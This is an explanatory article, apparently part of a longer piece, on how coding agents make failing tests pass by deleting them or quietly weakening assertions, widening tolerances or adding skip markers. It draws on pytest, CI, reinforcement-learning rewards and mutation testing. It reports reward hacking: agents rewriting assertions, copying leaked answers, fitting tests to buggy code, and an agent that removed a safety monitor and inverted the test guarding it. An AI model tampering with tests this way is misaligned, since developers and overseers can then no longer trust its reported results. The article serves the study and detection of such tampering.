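# Subtle weakening of unit test assertions compared with outright deletion of tests by coding agents

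## Unit tests, assertions and rewards for passing them

A coding agent is an AI system, built around a language model, that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands in it with little supervision. The companies that train these agents and the programmers who use them judge the work largely by automated tests, and usually count it as done if the tests pass. But the tests are files in the project, so an agent that can edit the project can often edit them too. It can then make a failing test pass either by repairing the code or by changing the test.

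A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and checks the result. pytest's *Get Started*, the introductory page for a widely used Python testing tool, begins with this one:

```python
def func(x):
    return x + 1

def test_answer():
    assert func(3) == 5
```

The first two lines are the code under test, and the last line checks it. The call `func(3)` runs the code on a chosen input, and 5 is the expected value, which somebody wrote in advance. The keyword `assert` makes the comparison an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. This one fails because 3 + 1 is 4, and pytest prints the line again with the actual value filled in: `assert 4 == 5`.

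Whether the code or the test is wrong depends on what `func` is meant to do. If it should add two, the 1 in the code should be a 2. If it should add one, the 5 in the test should be a 4. Either repair changes a single digit and makes the test pass, so a passing test doesn't show which repair was right.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's observed behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of a program's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. In most unit tests, the oracle is the assertion with its expected value. The paper compares real oracles with a hypothetical one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything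 that is correct. Even an honest test checks only part of a function's behaviour. The test above, for example, covers one input out of infinitely many, and a function that always returned 5 would pass it.

Requiring exact equality is also sometimes wrong. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly different from 0.3. For such cases, pytest's `approx` helper accepts any number close enough to the expected one. The largest difference an assertion accepts is its tolerance, and a reader who does not know the calculation will have trouble telling whether the chosen tolerance is sensible or too lax.

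### From a test run to a green build

A test runner finds the tests in a project, runs them and reports the outcomes. The runner pytest has six outcomes. Besides passed and failed, there is error, which means that the setup for a test failed before the test could start. The other three come from markers, which are short annotations that a programmer attaches to a test. If a test has a skip marker, pytest doesn't run it and reports it as "skipped". An xfail marker means that the programmer expects the test to fail. pytest normally still runs the test, but a failure counts as "xfailed" and does not fail the suite. If the test passes, pytest reports it as "xpassed", and by default that does not fail the suite either.

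Both markers have legitimate uses. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests that cannot succeed* mentions tests that make sense only on Windows, tests that need a currently unavailable database, and tests for an unfixed bug. The markers let the suite pass while such cases exist. To avoid clutter, pytest's default summary names only failures and errors, and gives just counts for skipped and xfailed tests. In a suite of 400 tests, a new skip marker changes the last line of the report from "400 passed" to "399 passed, 1 skipped".

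Instead of that line, automated systems often use only the exit code, a single number that the runner returns when a run ends. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven, including 0 when all tests passed, 1 when some failed and 5 when no tests were found. Skips and expected failures leave the code at 0.

Continuous integration (CI), the automatic running of tests and other checks on each proposed change, uses that number. The term originally referred to a working practice. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who has written about it since 2001, describes it in *Continuous Integration* (2024) as a practice in which every member of a team merges changes into the shared code at least daily and an automated build checks each merge. Early testing tools showed a progress bar that stayed green while tests passed and turned red when any failed, and programmers still speak of green and red builds. Fowler considers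 a build red even if only one test out of a thousand fails.

According to GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions*, GitHub automatically gives a check the status "success" if the exit code is 0 and "failure" if it is any other number. A project can require certain checks to succeed before anyone merges a change. A skipped job (a whole block of CI work, not a single test) also reports success, according to GitHub's *Status checks*.

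Fowler illustrates what a good test suite should achieve by imagining a mischievous imp that makes small changes to the product code, such as deleting a line or reversing a condition, but cannot touch the tests. If the suite is sound, any damage the imp does will make at least one test fail. This guarantee depends on the imp being unable to change the tests, but a coding agent with ordinary access to a repository can edit them.

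People remain as a second check. An agent, like a human programmer, normally submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. Reviewers read the diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* describes the display: the changed files in alphabetical order, added lines in green after a plus sign, removed lines in red after a minus sign. For an agent that chose to alter the test above, the diff would be this:

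```diff
 def test_answer():
-    assert func(3) == 5
+    assert func(3) == 4
```

A deleted test file would appear as a solid block of red, unless the reviewer had turned on the filter that hides deleted files. The edit shown here changes only one red line and one green line, possibly among several hundred others, and CI passes. Changing a test is also not suspicious in itself. Fowler describes a normal day's work as altering the product code and adding or changing tests along with it.

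### How passing tests becomes a reward

Coding agents also learn from test results through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a score on each attempt determines which behaviour becomes more likely. The tasks usually come from past changes to real software. Alibaba's Qwen team describes its method in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). An automated pipeline takes a pull request that fixed a known problem, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. It then builds a script that runs the tests, and confirms that the script fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one.

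The agent receives the broken version and a description of the problem. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, sets out the loop. Inside a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access, the agent issues a command, reads the output and issues another. It edits files and runs tests as it goes, until it submits. The reward is 1 if the test suite passes and 0 if not. *SWE-World* (2026) calls this the standard criterion. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, write it as a product over the *m* required tests:

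*R* = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₘ

Each *o* is 1 if its test passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole product zero. A patch that passes 199 of 200 tests therefore gets the same reward as one that passes none, even if only one assertion failed. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would make this less severe, but when Xu and colleagues tried it, the model's performance soon collapsed.

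Training then uses the score to adjust the model. By default, Xu and colleagues calculate an attempt's credit by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts at the same task from its own reward. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and two of them pass. A passing attempt has a reward of 1 and the other seven average 1/7, so its credit is about +0.86. A failing attempt has a reward of 0 and the other seven average 2/7, so its credit is about −0.29. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive credit more probable and those in attempts with negative credit less probable. In the simplest version, everything the model wrote during an attempt gets the same credit, whether it was a careful diagnosis or a lucky guess.

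This calculation ignores how an attempt passed. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth passes because the agent rewrote an assertion, the eighth gets a credit of +1, more than either success in the earlier example. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward or score without doing the task as intended. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special kind of false positive. Gaps in a test suite can let a wrong solution pass by accident, but in reward hacking the agent actively exploits a weakness in the set-up.

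Agents can also cheat without editing tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents in training that copied the answer from files the environment's builders had failed to remove, such as source copies and package caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The gap suggests how heavily a reward can select for a shortcut that works. The developers removed the leaks and also protected the test files against tampering.

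The Qwen team's taxonomy classes edits to tests as test-oracle tampering, which covers weakened assertions, changed expected outputs and added skip or xfail markers. The team separates this from tampering with the evaluation harness, the machinery around the tests, where an agent might change a time limit or the configuration that selects which tests run. The two categories are sometimes hard to distinguish. In one of the paper's examples of harness tampering, an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser planned a new marker to skip tests on versions of a software library that lacked the necessary feature. The team concedes that such a marker can also be legitimate.

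### Whose version of the tests counts

How much an agent gains by editing a test depends on which version of the test produces the score.

In everyday programming, the tests that run are normally the agent's version. A pull request includes changes to tests along with changes to code, and CI runs the project with all of those changes applied. Some training and evaluation environments work the same way, so an agent gets the same reward or score for weakening an assertion as for fixing the bug.

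Other environments protect the tests by hiding them from the agent or restoring them to their original form before scoring. The recipe that Xu and colleagues describe as standard uses hidden tests to decide the reward. An agent can still edit any tests it finds in the project, but its edits do not affect its score.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared different ways of restricting agents' access to tests. They took existing coding tasks and altered a test in each so that it contradicted the written instructions, in one case by changing an expected count from 2 to 3. No solution that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was evidence of cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. When the agents could read the tests and the grader undid any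 edits before scoring, performance on the original tasks recovered and editing the tests no longer helped agents pass. Agents could still cheat in other ways, such as by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the answer the test requires.

The arrangement is not always clear to the agent. In a transcript from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent deciding whether to restore a test file it had changed reasoned that the grader might have replaced the tests or might be running its own. The protection also covers only the score. The altered test stays in the agent's patch, so anyone who merges the patch into a real project also merges the altered test.

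### From deleted files to single digits

The bluntest edit is to delete a test file. Zhong and colleagues cite a programmer who complained that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. Smaller edits can also make the build pass. An agent could delete only the assertion in `test_answer`, leaving a test that runs the code but checks nothing, or mark the test as skip or xfail. It could replace the 5 with `approx(5, abs=1)`, which accepts anything from 4 to 6, including the faulty 4. It could also change the 5 to a 4, which looks just as harmless in a diff. If weakening a test means making it accept everything it accepted before and something more, this last edit does not weaken the test, because the new version rejects 5, the original right answer.

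Deleting a test is much easier for a reviewer to notice than weakening an assertion, but the agent gains almost the same from either if it is graded on its own version of the tests. This raises the questions of why weakened assertions get past reviewers and automated checks, and whether training favours them. If developers penalise deleted test files but overlook widened tolerances, the reward may push agents towards the edits that are hardest to see.

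## What makes an edited test weaker

A test divides everything the code might do into behaviours it accepts and behaviours it rejects. An edit weakens the test if the new version accepts everything the old one accepted, plus something the old one rejected, as when `approx(5, abs=1)` replaces the 5 in `test_answer`. If *A*(*t*) is the set of behaviours that a test *t* accepts, then replacing *t* with *t*′ is a weakening when

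*A*(*t*) ⊊ *A*(*t*′)

The symbol means that the second set contains everything in the first and more. If the inclusion is reversed, the edit strengthens the test.

"Accepts" here means only that the test does not make the suite fail. The definition therefore covers skip and xfail markers, which leave the assertion unchanged but stop it from failing the build. Deletion is the limiting case, because a deleted test cannot fail and so accepts every possible behaviour.

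*A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) includes internal variables, running time and memory use in a program's behaviour, along with the returned value. Most assertions check only one of these, so many different behaviours can pass even a strict test. For example, a version of `func` that took an hour to return 5 would pass `test_answer`.

Code passes a suite only if it passes every test, so deleting one of two tests that check the same thing doesn't change which code the suite accepts. The definition also doesn't measure how much an edit matters. Widening a tolerance from one part in a million to one part in 100,000 is a weakening, but perhaps no real bug would produce an error between those two limits.

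### Measuring the loss with planted bugs

The practical measure of a test's strength is its detection power, the share of realistic bugs that make it fail. The usual way to estimate it is mutation testing, which automates the work of Fowler's imp. A tool makes one small change to the product code, runs the tests, records whether any fail, and undoes the change before making the next. Each altered version of the code is called a mutant.

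In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) used mutants that flip a comparison, swap a plus and a minus sign, negate a condition, or change a number *c* to *c* + 1 or to 0. They planted up to 120 in each project and discarded any that did not compile. The mutation score is the number of mutants the tests catch divided by the number that compiled.

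The function below calculates a sample variance, a measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. It squares each number's distance from the mean, adds up the squares and divides by one less than the count.

```python
def sample_variance(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    mean = sum(xs) / n
    return sum((x - mean) ** 2 for x in xs) / (n - 1)

def test_sample_variance():
    data = [7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13] * 2 + [8, 9, 11, 12] * 2
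    assert sample_variance(data) == pytest.approx(4.0, rel=1e-6)
```

The test data has 20 values with a mean of 10. The squared distances add up to 76, and 76/19 is 4.0. Four plausible mistakes give other results:

- dividing by *n*: 76/20 = 3.80
- dividing by *n* − 2: 76/18 ≈ 4.22
- returning the square root, which is the standard deviation: 2.0
- forgetting to subtract the mean: 2,076/19 ≈ 109.3

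A mutation tool would produce the first two by changing the 1 in `n - 1` to 0 or to 2. Dividing by *n* is also an easy mistake for a person to make, because it is the correct way to compute the population variance.

Suppose that this is the only test of the function in a suite of 400. The table compares the original with four edited versions.

| Version of the test | Results accepted | Mutants caught | Lines changed | Tests in the suite | Function lines covered |
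|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, `rel=1e-6` | 3.999996 to 4.000004 | 4 of 4 | none | 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Tolerance widened to `rel=0.1` | 3.6 to 4.4 | 2 of 4 | 1 removed, 1 added | 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Assertion reduced to `is not None` | anything except `None` | 0 of 4 | 1 removed, 1 added | 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Non-strict xfail marker added | anything | 0 of 4 | 1 added | 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Test deleted | anything | 0 of 4 | 3 removed | 399 | 0 of 3 |

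`rel=0.1` allows a difference of a tenth of the expected value, here 0.4, so both wrong divisors pass. An absolute tolerance of 0.1 would still have caught all four mutants. The last three versions catch none of the mutants.

The three columns on the right show how visible each edit is, which is easy to confuse with how much detection power it removes. Deletion lowers the number of tests and the coverage, the share of product lines that the tests run. The not-None check and the xfail marker reduce detection of these four bugs just as much but change neither figure. The size of the diff is no better a guide to detection power. Widening the tolerance and reducing the assertion to `is not None` each replace a single line, but the first stops the test from catching half the mutants and the second stops it from catching any. Moving a test file to another folder can add hundreds of lines to a diff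 without affecting detection.

### How far to trust the count

A mutation score depends on which mutants the tool generates. Two more mutants of the variance function, changing the exponent from 2 to 3 or to 0, would give results of 0 and about 1.05. The test with the widened tolerance rejects both, so its score would rise from 2 of 4 to 4 of 6 with no change to the test. Measuring how much an edit weakens a test therefore requires running the old and new versions against the same mutants. Even then, the mutants only stand in for real bugs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found a relationship between catching mutants and catching real faults, and another that found the correlation only under restricted conditions.

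Crashes can also make a weak assertion look better than it is. If a mutant makes `sample_variance` divide by zero, Python raises an error and the test fails before reaching any comparison. The not-None version would get credit for catching that mutant, but so would a test with no assertion. Shi and colleagues therefore measure what they call oracle strength. They alter only return values and the way a function raises errors, and they give no credit when a test fails merely because something crashed.

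To find vacuous tests, Pasternak and colleagues replace the body of each function with a stub that does nothing, which in Python returns `None`, and check which tests still pass. The not-None check fails on this stub, so it does not count as vacuous, even though it catches none of the four mistakes above. This can happen without the agent intending it, since `is not None` is a common assertion.

Coverage is a poor measure of how well tests detect bugs, because it records whether a line ran, not whether a test checked the result. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, describes a case where an agent's tests ran a function for handling mailbox messages but still passed when a mutant made the function do nothing. The reference tests failed on the mutant because they used cases with a visible effect, such as a deletion that shrank the mailbox from three messages to one.

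*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a test from an air traffic control simulator. The test checked the width of a holding pattern, the oval that an aircraft flies while it waits, and allowed an error of 6% either way. A mutant that cut the speed from 230 to 200 knots shrank the oval by 24%. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed, so the expected width shrank too.

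Canedo removed such dependencies step by step, and the share of 46 mutants caught rose from 26.09% to 45.65%. The number of assertions and their coverage did not change. One of these repairs recovered a single mutant that the older hand-written tests already caught, so that dependency had not reduced the whole suite's detection. Canedo then deliberately made the expected value in a sound test of another component depend on the code under test, and detection fell by 4 mutants out of 19. In the variance example, the equivalent edit would replace `4.0` with `sample_variance(data)`. The test would then compare the function's output with itself, so it would pass even if the function computed the wrong variance.

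### Inverted assertions and replaced values

Changing the 5 in `test_answer` to a 4 neither weakens nor strengthens the test, because neither version accepts every value the other accepts. The same is true of inverting the assertion to `assert func(3) != 5`, which accepts every value except 5, the only value the original accepted.

Changing a test to match a bug can do more lasting harm than deleting the test. Suppose an agent writes a sample variance function that divides by *n*, sees the test fail, and changes the expected value from 4.0 to 3.8 so that it passes. When somebody later corrects the divisor to *n* − 1, the function returns 4.0 and the test fails, which looks like evidence against the correction. If the agent had deleted the test, the correction would not have caused this failure.

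Mutation testing does not reveal the problem either, because the tool creates its mutants from the current code. When that code contains the faulty divisor, the edited test catches all four mutants, including one that is the correct formula. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the research, states the general rule that an expectation taken from the current code catches later changes but not existing bugs.

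Pasternak and colleagues found an agent changing a test to match faulty code while it wrote tests for pyflwdir, a Python library for working with river networks. The agent's first version of the test expected a `ValueError` when the caller left out required inputs. The source contained a check meant to raise that error, but when the test ran, the code instead raised a `TypeError` later, when it tried to subtract one missing value from another. The agent rewrote the test to expect the `TypeError`, and the suite finished with 59 passing tests, one of which will fail if someone fixes the check.

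In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reported that the agent also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. Restoring the monitor would then make the build fail.

### When the old test was wrong

It would be convenient if every inverted assertion were a bad sign, but one of the examples in *ImpossibleBench* points the other way. It involves scikit-learn, a machine-learning library whose `clone` function copies a model's settings into a new model. The test makes a model with a Python class as one of its settings, clones it, and compares the setting in the two models. Zhong and colleagues had planted a contradiction by making the test assert that the two were different objects. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet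 3.7, made this edit and added a comment explaining that there is only one copy of a class in Python:

```diff
-    assert clf.empty is not clf2.empty
+    assert clf.empty is clf2.empty
```

Zhong and colleagues reasonably count this as cheating, because the instructions told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. But the agent's edit restored the correct assertion. The same line, `assert clf.empty is clf2.empty`, is in *test_base.py*, scikit-learn's real test file.

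The same file contains a test that clones a model and asserts `selector is not new_selector`, because a clone must be a separate object. Removing `not` there would make the test accept a `clone` function that copied nothing. The two edits would look almost identical in a diff, and the comment would be little help to a reviewer, since an agent can write a fluent explanation for either.

Telling harmless edits from harmful ones requires the specification, meaning whatever settles what the code is supposed to do, such as documentation, a bug report, or an agreement among its maintainers. Let *S* be the set of behaviours that the specification allows. A weakening is harmful if the test newly accepts anything outside *S*, and harmless otherwise. For the variance of the 20 numbers above, *S* contains 4.0 and whatever rounding error is tolerable, so nearly everything the wider tolerance newly accepts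 is wrong. Replacing an expected value is legitimate if the new value lies in *S* and the old one did not. The diff shows the old and new tests but usually not *S*, which sometimes nobody has written down.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) draws the same distinction in terms of failures. A failure on faulty code is a true positive, a failure on correct code is a false positive, and loosening a test can remove either. The paper also notes that engineers may disagree about the correct behaviour, but sets this problem aside by assuming that they agree, which a reviewer of an agent's pull request can't always do.

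Tests that reject correct code are common. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a sorting test that expects items with equal keys in a particular order, which can impose a requirement that nobody specified. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for such cases in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that human annotators had already screened. In one case, a date form field in Django, a web framework, crashed when a request contained an enormous year, month or day. The official test requires the repaired code to return exactly the text "0-0-0", but this requirement isn't in the bug report. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

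Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each problem description alongside its tests, and flagged a problem when both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. They flagged 23% of the 500 problems. Among problems where the answer was already known, the method flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those that were fine.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches from earlier agents that had failed the originals. Of these, 61% passed. Some of the passing patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can also accept bad patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed.

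The Django test shows how little room there can be for a correct edit. If it checked only that the code does not crash, instead of comparing the result with "0-0-0", it would accept the reasonable fix but also a patch that quietly replaced the impossible date with today's. A better test would allow the submitted values as well as "0-0-0" and reject anything that looks like a valid date. To write that test, or recognise it in a pull request, a programmer has to know how the field treats other invalid dates, and that information is in neither the bug report nor the diff.

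## Assertions that accept more, through wider tolerances, looser patterns and weaker comparisons

An agent can keep an assertion running but make it accept more than it did before. In a numeric comparison, it can do this by raising the tolerance. The effect depends on the comparison function, because Python's common ones combine relative and absolute tolerances differently.

### How Python's helpers calculate a tolerance

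A relative tolerance is a fraction of the expected value, and an absolute tolerance is a fixed distance from it. pytest's `approx` calculates both and uses the larger:

|actual − expected| ≤ max(`rel` × |expected|, `abs`)

In pytest's source code, the defaults are 1e-6 (one millionth) for `rel` and 1e-12 (a millionth of a millionth) for `abs`. The numerical library NumPy has a function called `allclose`, which adds the two together instead. According to NumPy's documentation, it accepts two numbers if

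|actual − expected| ≤ `atol` + `rtol` × |expected|

with defaults of 1e-8 for `atol` and 1e-5 for `rtol`. Python's built-in testing tool, unittest, has `assertAlmostEqual`, which uses no relative tolerance. According to Python's documentation, it rounds the difference to seven decimal places and checks that the result is zero. The difference can therefore be at most about 5e-8, half of the 1e-7 that pytest's documentation gives.

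These are the largest differences that each helper accepts by default:

| Expected value | `approx` | `allclose` | `assertAlmostEqual` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 5e-8 |
| 4 | 4e-6 | 4e-5 | 5e-8 |
| 2e-9 | 1e-12 | 1e-8 | 5e-8 |

Replacing one assertion helper with another can change the tolerance even when no number changes in the diff. If a programmer modernises an old test by replacing `assertAlmostEqual(x, 4.0)` with `assert x == approx(4.0)`, the tolerance becomes 80 times larger.

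An absolute tolerance can also be larger than the expected value itself. Suppose a function calculates the thickness of a coating in metres, and the right answer is 2e-9. With its default settings, `allclose` accepts anything from about −8e-9 to 1.2e-8, so the function could return zero, or even a negative thickness, and pass. NumPy's documentation warns about this default. In `allclose`, the absolute tolerance exceeds the relative one whenever the expected value is below a thousandth. The default absolute tolerance in `approx` is 10,000 times smaller, and it exceeds the relative one only when the expected value is below a millionth.

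Arrays make the problem harder to see, because one pair of settings covers every element. In an example from NumPy's documentation, `allclose` returns True when comparing `[1e10, 1e-8]` with the reference `[1.00001e10, 1e-9]`, although the second element is ten times its reference value. `allclose` also stretches arrays of different shapes to fit each other, so an array containing a single 4.0 passes a test that expects a hundred of them. `approx` rejects an array of the wrong shape.

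If a test gives `approx` both tolerances, pytest applies the looser one. If it gives only `abs`, pytest ignores the relative tolerance. The assertion `x == approx(1000000, abs=0.01)` therefore accepts a difference of up to 0.01. Adding `rel=1e-6` raises the accepted difference to 1, even though it is the default value and looks like an extra requirement. Adding an absolute tolerance can weaken an assertion even more. With `abs=0.1`, an assertion that expects 0.02 accepts anything from −0.08 to 0.12.

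When the relative tolerance determines the accepted interval, that interval is 2 × `rel` × |expected| wide. Raising `rel` from `1e-6` to `0.1` changes only one number in the diff but makes the interval 100,000 times as wide, whatever the expected value.

The detection power a test loses when its tolerance is widened depends on how many wrong results lie in the newly accepted part of the interval, which can't be determined from the size of the tolerance. In the variance example, the nearest wrong answer was 5% off, so the tolerance could have grown almost 50,000-fold before any of the four mutants passed.

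### Why correct code sometimes fails its tests

Programmers often have good reasons to widen a tolerance. Computers round after every step of a calculation, so a harmless change to the order in which numbers are added can alter the last digit and break a test for exact equality. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Moving to other hardware can have the same effect, because chips that do many additions in parallel may combine the partial results in a different order each time. Such differences are usually tiny. Python's floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors in a short calculation like the sample variance are far smaller than one part in a million.

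The results of random algorithms vary much more. Many machine-learning programs make random choices while they run, so a test of their results can be flaky, meaning it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, examined 75 bug reports and code changes in which developers of 20 projects dealt with flaky tests. Random algorithms were the cause in 45 cases, floating-point calculations in 5 and hardware in 1.

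One of the tests trains a program to play a simple game and asserts that its average score is above 20. The program makes some of its moves at random, so a correct version occasionally scores lower. Developers most often fixed such tests by adjusting the threshold. A widened bound by itself is therefore weak evidence of cheating in a machine-learning project.

*Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* (2023) lists "too restrictive range", where an assertion's range excludes some valid results, among the recognised causes of flakiness. In these cases the old test was wrong, and widening the range corrects it.

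Developers can deal with a flaky test in other ways, but each has a drawback. They can use a fixed seed, the starting number that determines what a random number generator produces. The test then gives the same result every time, but it runs on only one sequence of random numbers and can miss bugs that another would expose. They can rerun a failed test until it passes, but reruns can mask a real bug when the flakiness comes from the product code, according to *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021). Some developers disable the test, as *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019) reports. With a moderately wider tolerance, the test can at least still catch some bugs.

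Agents can also use flakiness as an excuse for loosening an assertion, and the excuse is hard to refute by rerunning the original code a few times. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the tests of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. They found 62 flaky tests among about 27,000, with a median failure probability of 0.0009. At that rate, a tester would need about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But flakiness this rare cannot explain a test that fails ten times out of ten on an agent's new code.

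### Setting a bound from repeated runs

Most developers choose tolerances by intuition. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) presents a tool that calculates them from the results of many runs. The tool looks for a bound that correct code will rarely exceed, so it must estimate how often results will be more extreme than any seen so far. It uses a method that hydrologists use to estimate the risk of extreme floods.

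The tool first runs the test 100 times and records the value that the assertion checks. It keeps the values above a high threshold and fits a curve to them, running the test again if it has too few values for a good fit. In the simplest case the curve is exponential, and the probability that a value already above the threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is

*P*(excess > *y*) = e^(−*y*/σ)

where σ describes how slowly large values become rare. Making failures ten times rarer then always requires moving the bound by the same distance, about 2.3σ. Some distributions have heavier tails, in which extreme values are so common that no useful bound exists. FLEX then falls back on a bound based on the observed extremes, or marks the test for automatic reruns.

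One of the flaky tests in pyPESTO, a library for fitting models to data, checks that a random algorithm's output follows the right distribution. It uses a distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The assertion required a distance below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. The researchers had observed distances up to 0.15, but a later run could exceed that. A bound of 1.0 would have stopped the failures but made the test nearly useless. FLEX estimated that correct code would pass 99.9% of the time with a bound of 0.2 and 99.99% of the time with 0.3. The researchers proposed 0.2, and the developers accepted it. A million further runs confirmed the estimate.

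Dutta and colleagues tried FLEX on 35 flaky tests from 21 projects. It proposed fixes for 28 of them, a new bound for 19 and rerunning the test for 9. For the other 7, the bound was already looser than the one FLEX calculated. The researchers sent developers 19 pull requests, each fixing one test. By publication, developers had accepted 9 and rejected 6, and 4 were pending.

The rejections are informative because FLEX assumes that the code under test is correct and fits a bound to whatever it produces, so a bug that makes the results erratic also makes the bound wider. A test in Microsoft's hummingbird library compared a model's predictions with those of a converted version of the same model and allowed an absolute difference of 1e-5. FLEX calculated that the test needed a tolerance of about 3.27, more than 300,000 times as large. The developers investigated and found a bug in their code,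 which an agent would have hidden if it had widened the tolerance until the test passed. In the gensim project, the failures came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several parallel operations finishes first.

In the zfit project, a test required a statistical measure of agreement to be above 1e-6. FLEX proposed lowering this to 1e-8, but the developers chose 1e-7 because they wanted fewer false alarms for now and planned to investigate why the values were so low. The smaller number makes this test weaker, but the same change to the relative tolerance in `approx` would usually make a test stricter. A reviewer therefore has to read the comparison around the changed number to tell whether the edit weakened the test.

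### What a looser bound costs

A bound that never causes a false alarm may also miss many bugs. *FASER*, by Xia, Dutta and colleagues (2023), measured both effects. Their tool runs a test 100 times on the correct code and 100 times on each mutant. It discards mutants that crash the test and those whose results look the same as the correct code's. For each possible bound, it then estimates how often the correct code would pass and how often the remaining mutants would fail. Because results vary from run to run, a mutant that fails the test in 60 of 100 runs counts as 0.6 of a caught mutant.

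The main example comes from cleverhans, a library of methods for fooling machine-learning models. One of its tests makes small changes to 100 inputs and records the fraction for which the model's answer stays the same, so a low fraction means the attack works. The developers required the fraction to be below 0.5, but in 100 runs of the correct code it never went above 0.24.

| Required to be below | Correct code passes | Mutants caught |
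|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 84% of runs | 95% |
| 0.29 | at least 99% of runs | 88% |
| 0.5 (the developers' choice) | every run | 77% |

Relaxing the bound from 0.18 to 0.29 lowers detection by 7 percentage points and removes nearly all of the false alarms. Relaxing it further to 0.5 lowers detection by another 11 points and removes almost no more false alarms. One bug that can pass at 0.5 is a plus sign in place of a minus in the line that sets the attack's starting point. It weakens the attack, but not enough to push the fraction above 0.5.

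Tightening the bound of 0.5 in another cleverhans test gained almost nothing, because only 1.7% of the mutants' results fell between that bound and the highest value from the correct code. At the other extreme, a test from ParlAI, a Facebook project for building dialogue systems, had a bound so loose that it caught none of the mutants, but it caught 26% with the bound that FASER proposed. There is no general rule for how much detection a wider tolerance loses, so the loss has to be measured for each test.

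Xia and colleagues examined 87 tests from 22 projects. In 23 of them, a tighter bound would have raised the mutation score by at least 5 percentage points while correct code still passed at least 99% of the time. Their average score rose from 36% to 52%. The researchers had left out tests that were already flaky, so the share of loose bounds among all tests of random algorithms is probably lower. Developers accepted 14 of the researchers' 19 pull requests, and the other 5 were still pending. The developers of deepchem, a chemistry library, said they had chosen loose bounds because flaky tests had wasted their time. People under pressure to keep a build passing therefore accept weaker tests, as agents do, though usually after a test has failed on correct code.

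### Evidence for a justified widening

Both groups of researchers sent developers evidence along with the new number. With each FLEX pull request came the number of failures, the number of runs and the bounds for several failure rates. The FASER pull requests showed how the results of the correct code and of the mutants were distributed. Together they suggest what a pull request that widens a tolerance should contain:

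- how often the original test failed on the original code, and in how many runs
- what makes the results vary, such as a random algorithm or the order of additions
- how the results are distributed, and how often correct code should fail at the new bound
- how many mutants the test catches at the old bound and at the new one

The second item matters because the statistics can't be used to distinguish a random algorithm from an intermittent bug. The fourth shows what the project gives up. An agent that widened the tolerance on the sample variance to 10% would have trouble with the first item, because the variance function gives the same answer every time on the same data. The original test would therefore have passed on the original code in every run.

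When a legitimate code change makes a test fail, the test's past results on the old code don't help. This happened to one of the FASER bounds, in the statistics library PyMC, which the developers adjusted after a later change shifted the results and the test failed. In such cases, someone has to argue from the specification that the new results are right, because rerunning the new code shows only that it produces them consistently.

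Gathering this evidence takes modest resources. FLEX needed only 100 runs for 17 of its 35 tests. FASER used more computing time because it also ran the mutants, but Xia and colleagues put the average cost at $2.55 per test. A coding agent could gather the evidence itself and attach the results.

### Looser patterns for error messages

Tests also check that code fails properly. In Python, an error that interrupts a program is an exception, and each exception has a type and usually a message. `pytest.raises` passes only if the code inside it raises an exception of the expected type. The following test checks that a function rejects an impossible network port number:

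```python
def test_port_too_high():
    message = "^port must be between 1 and 65535, got 70000$"
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match=message):
        set_port(70000)
```

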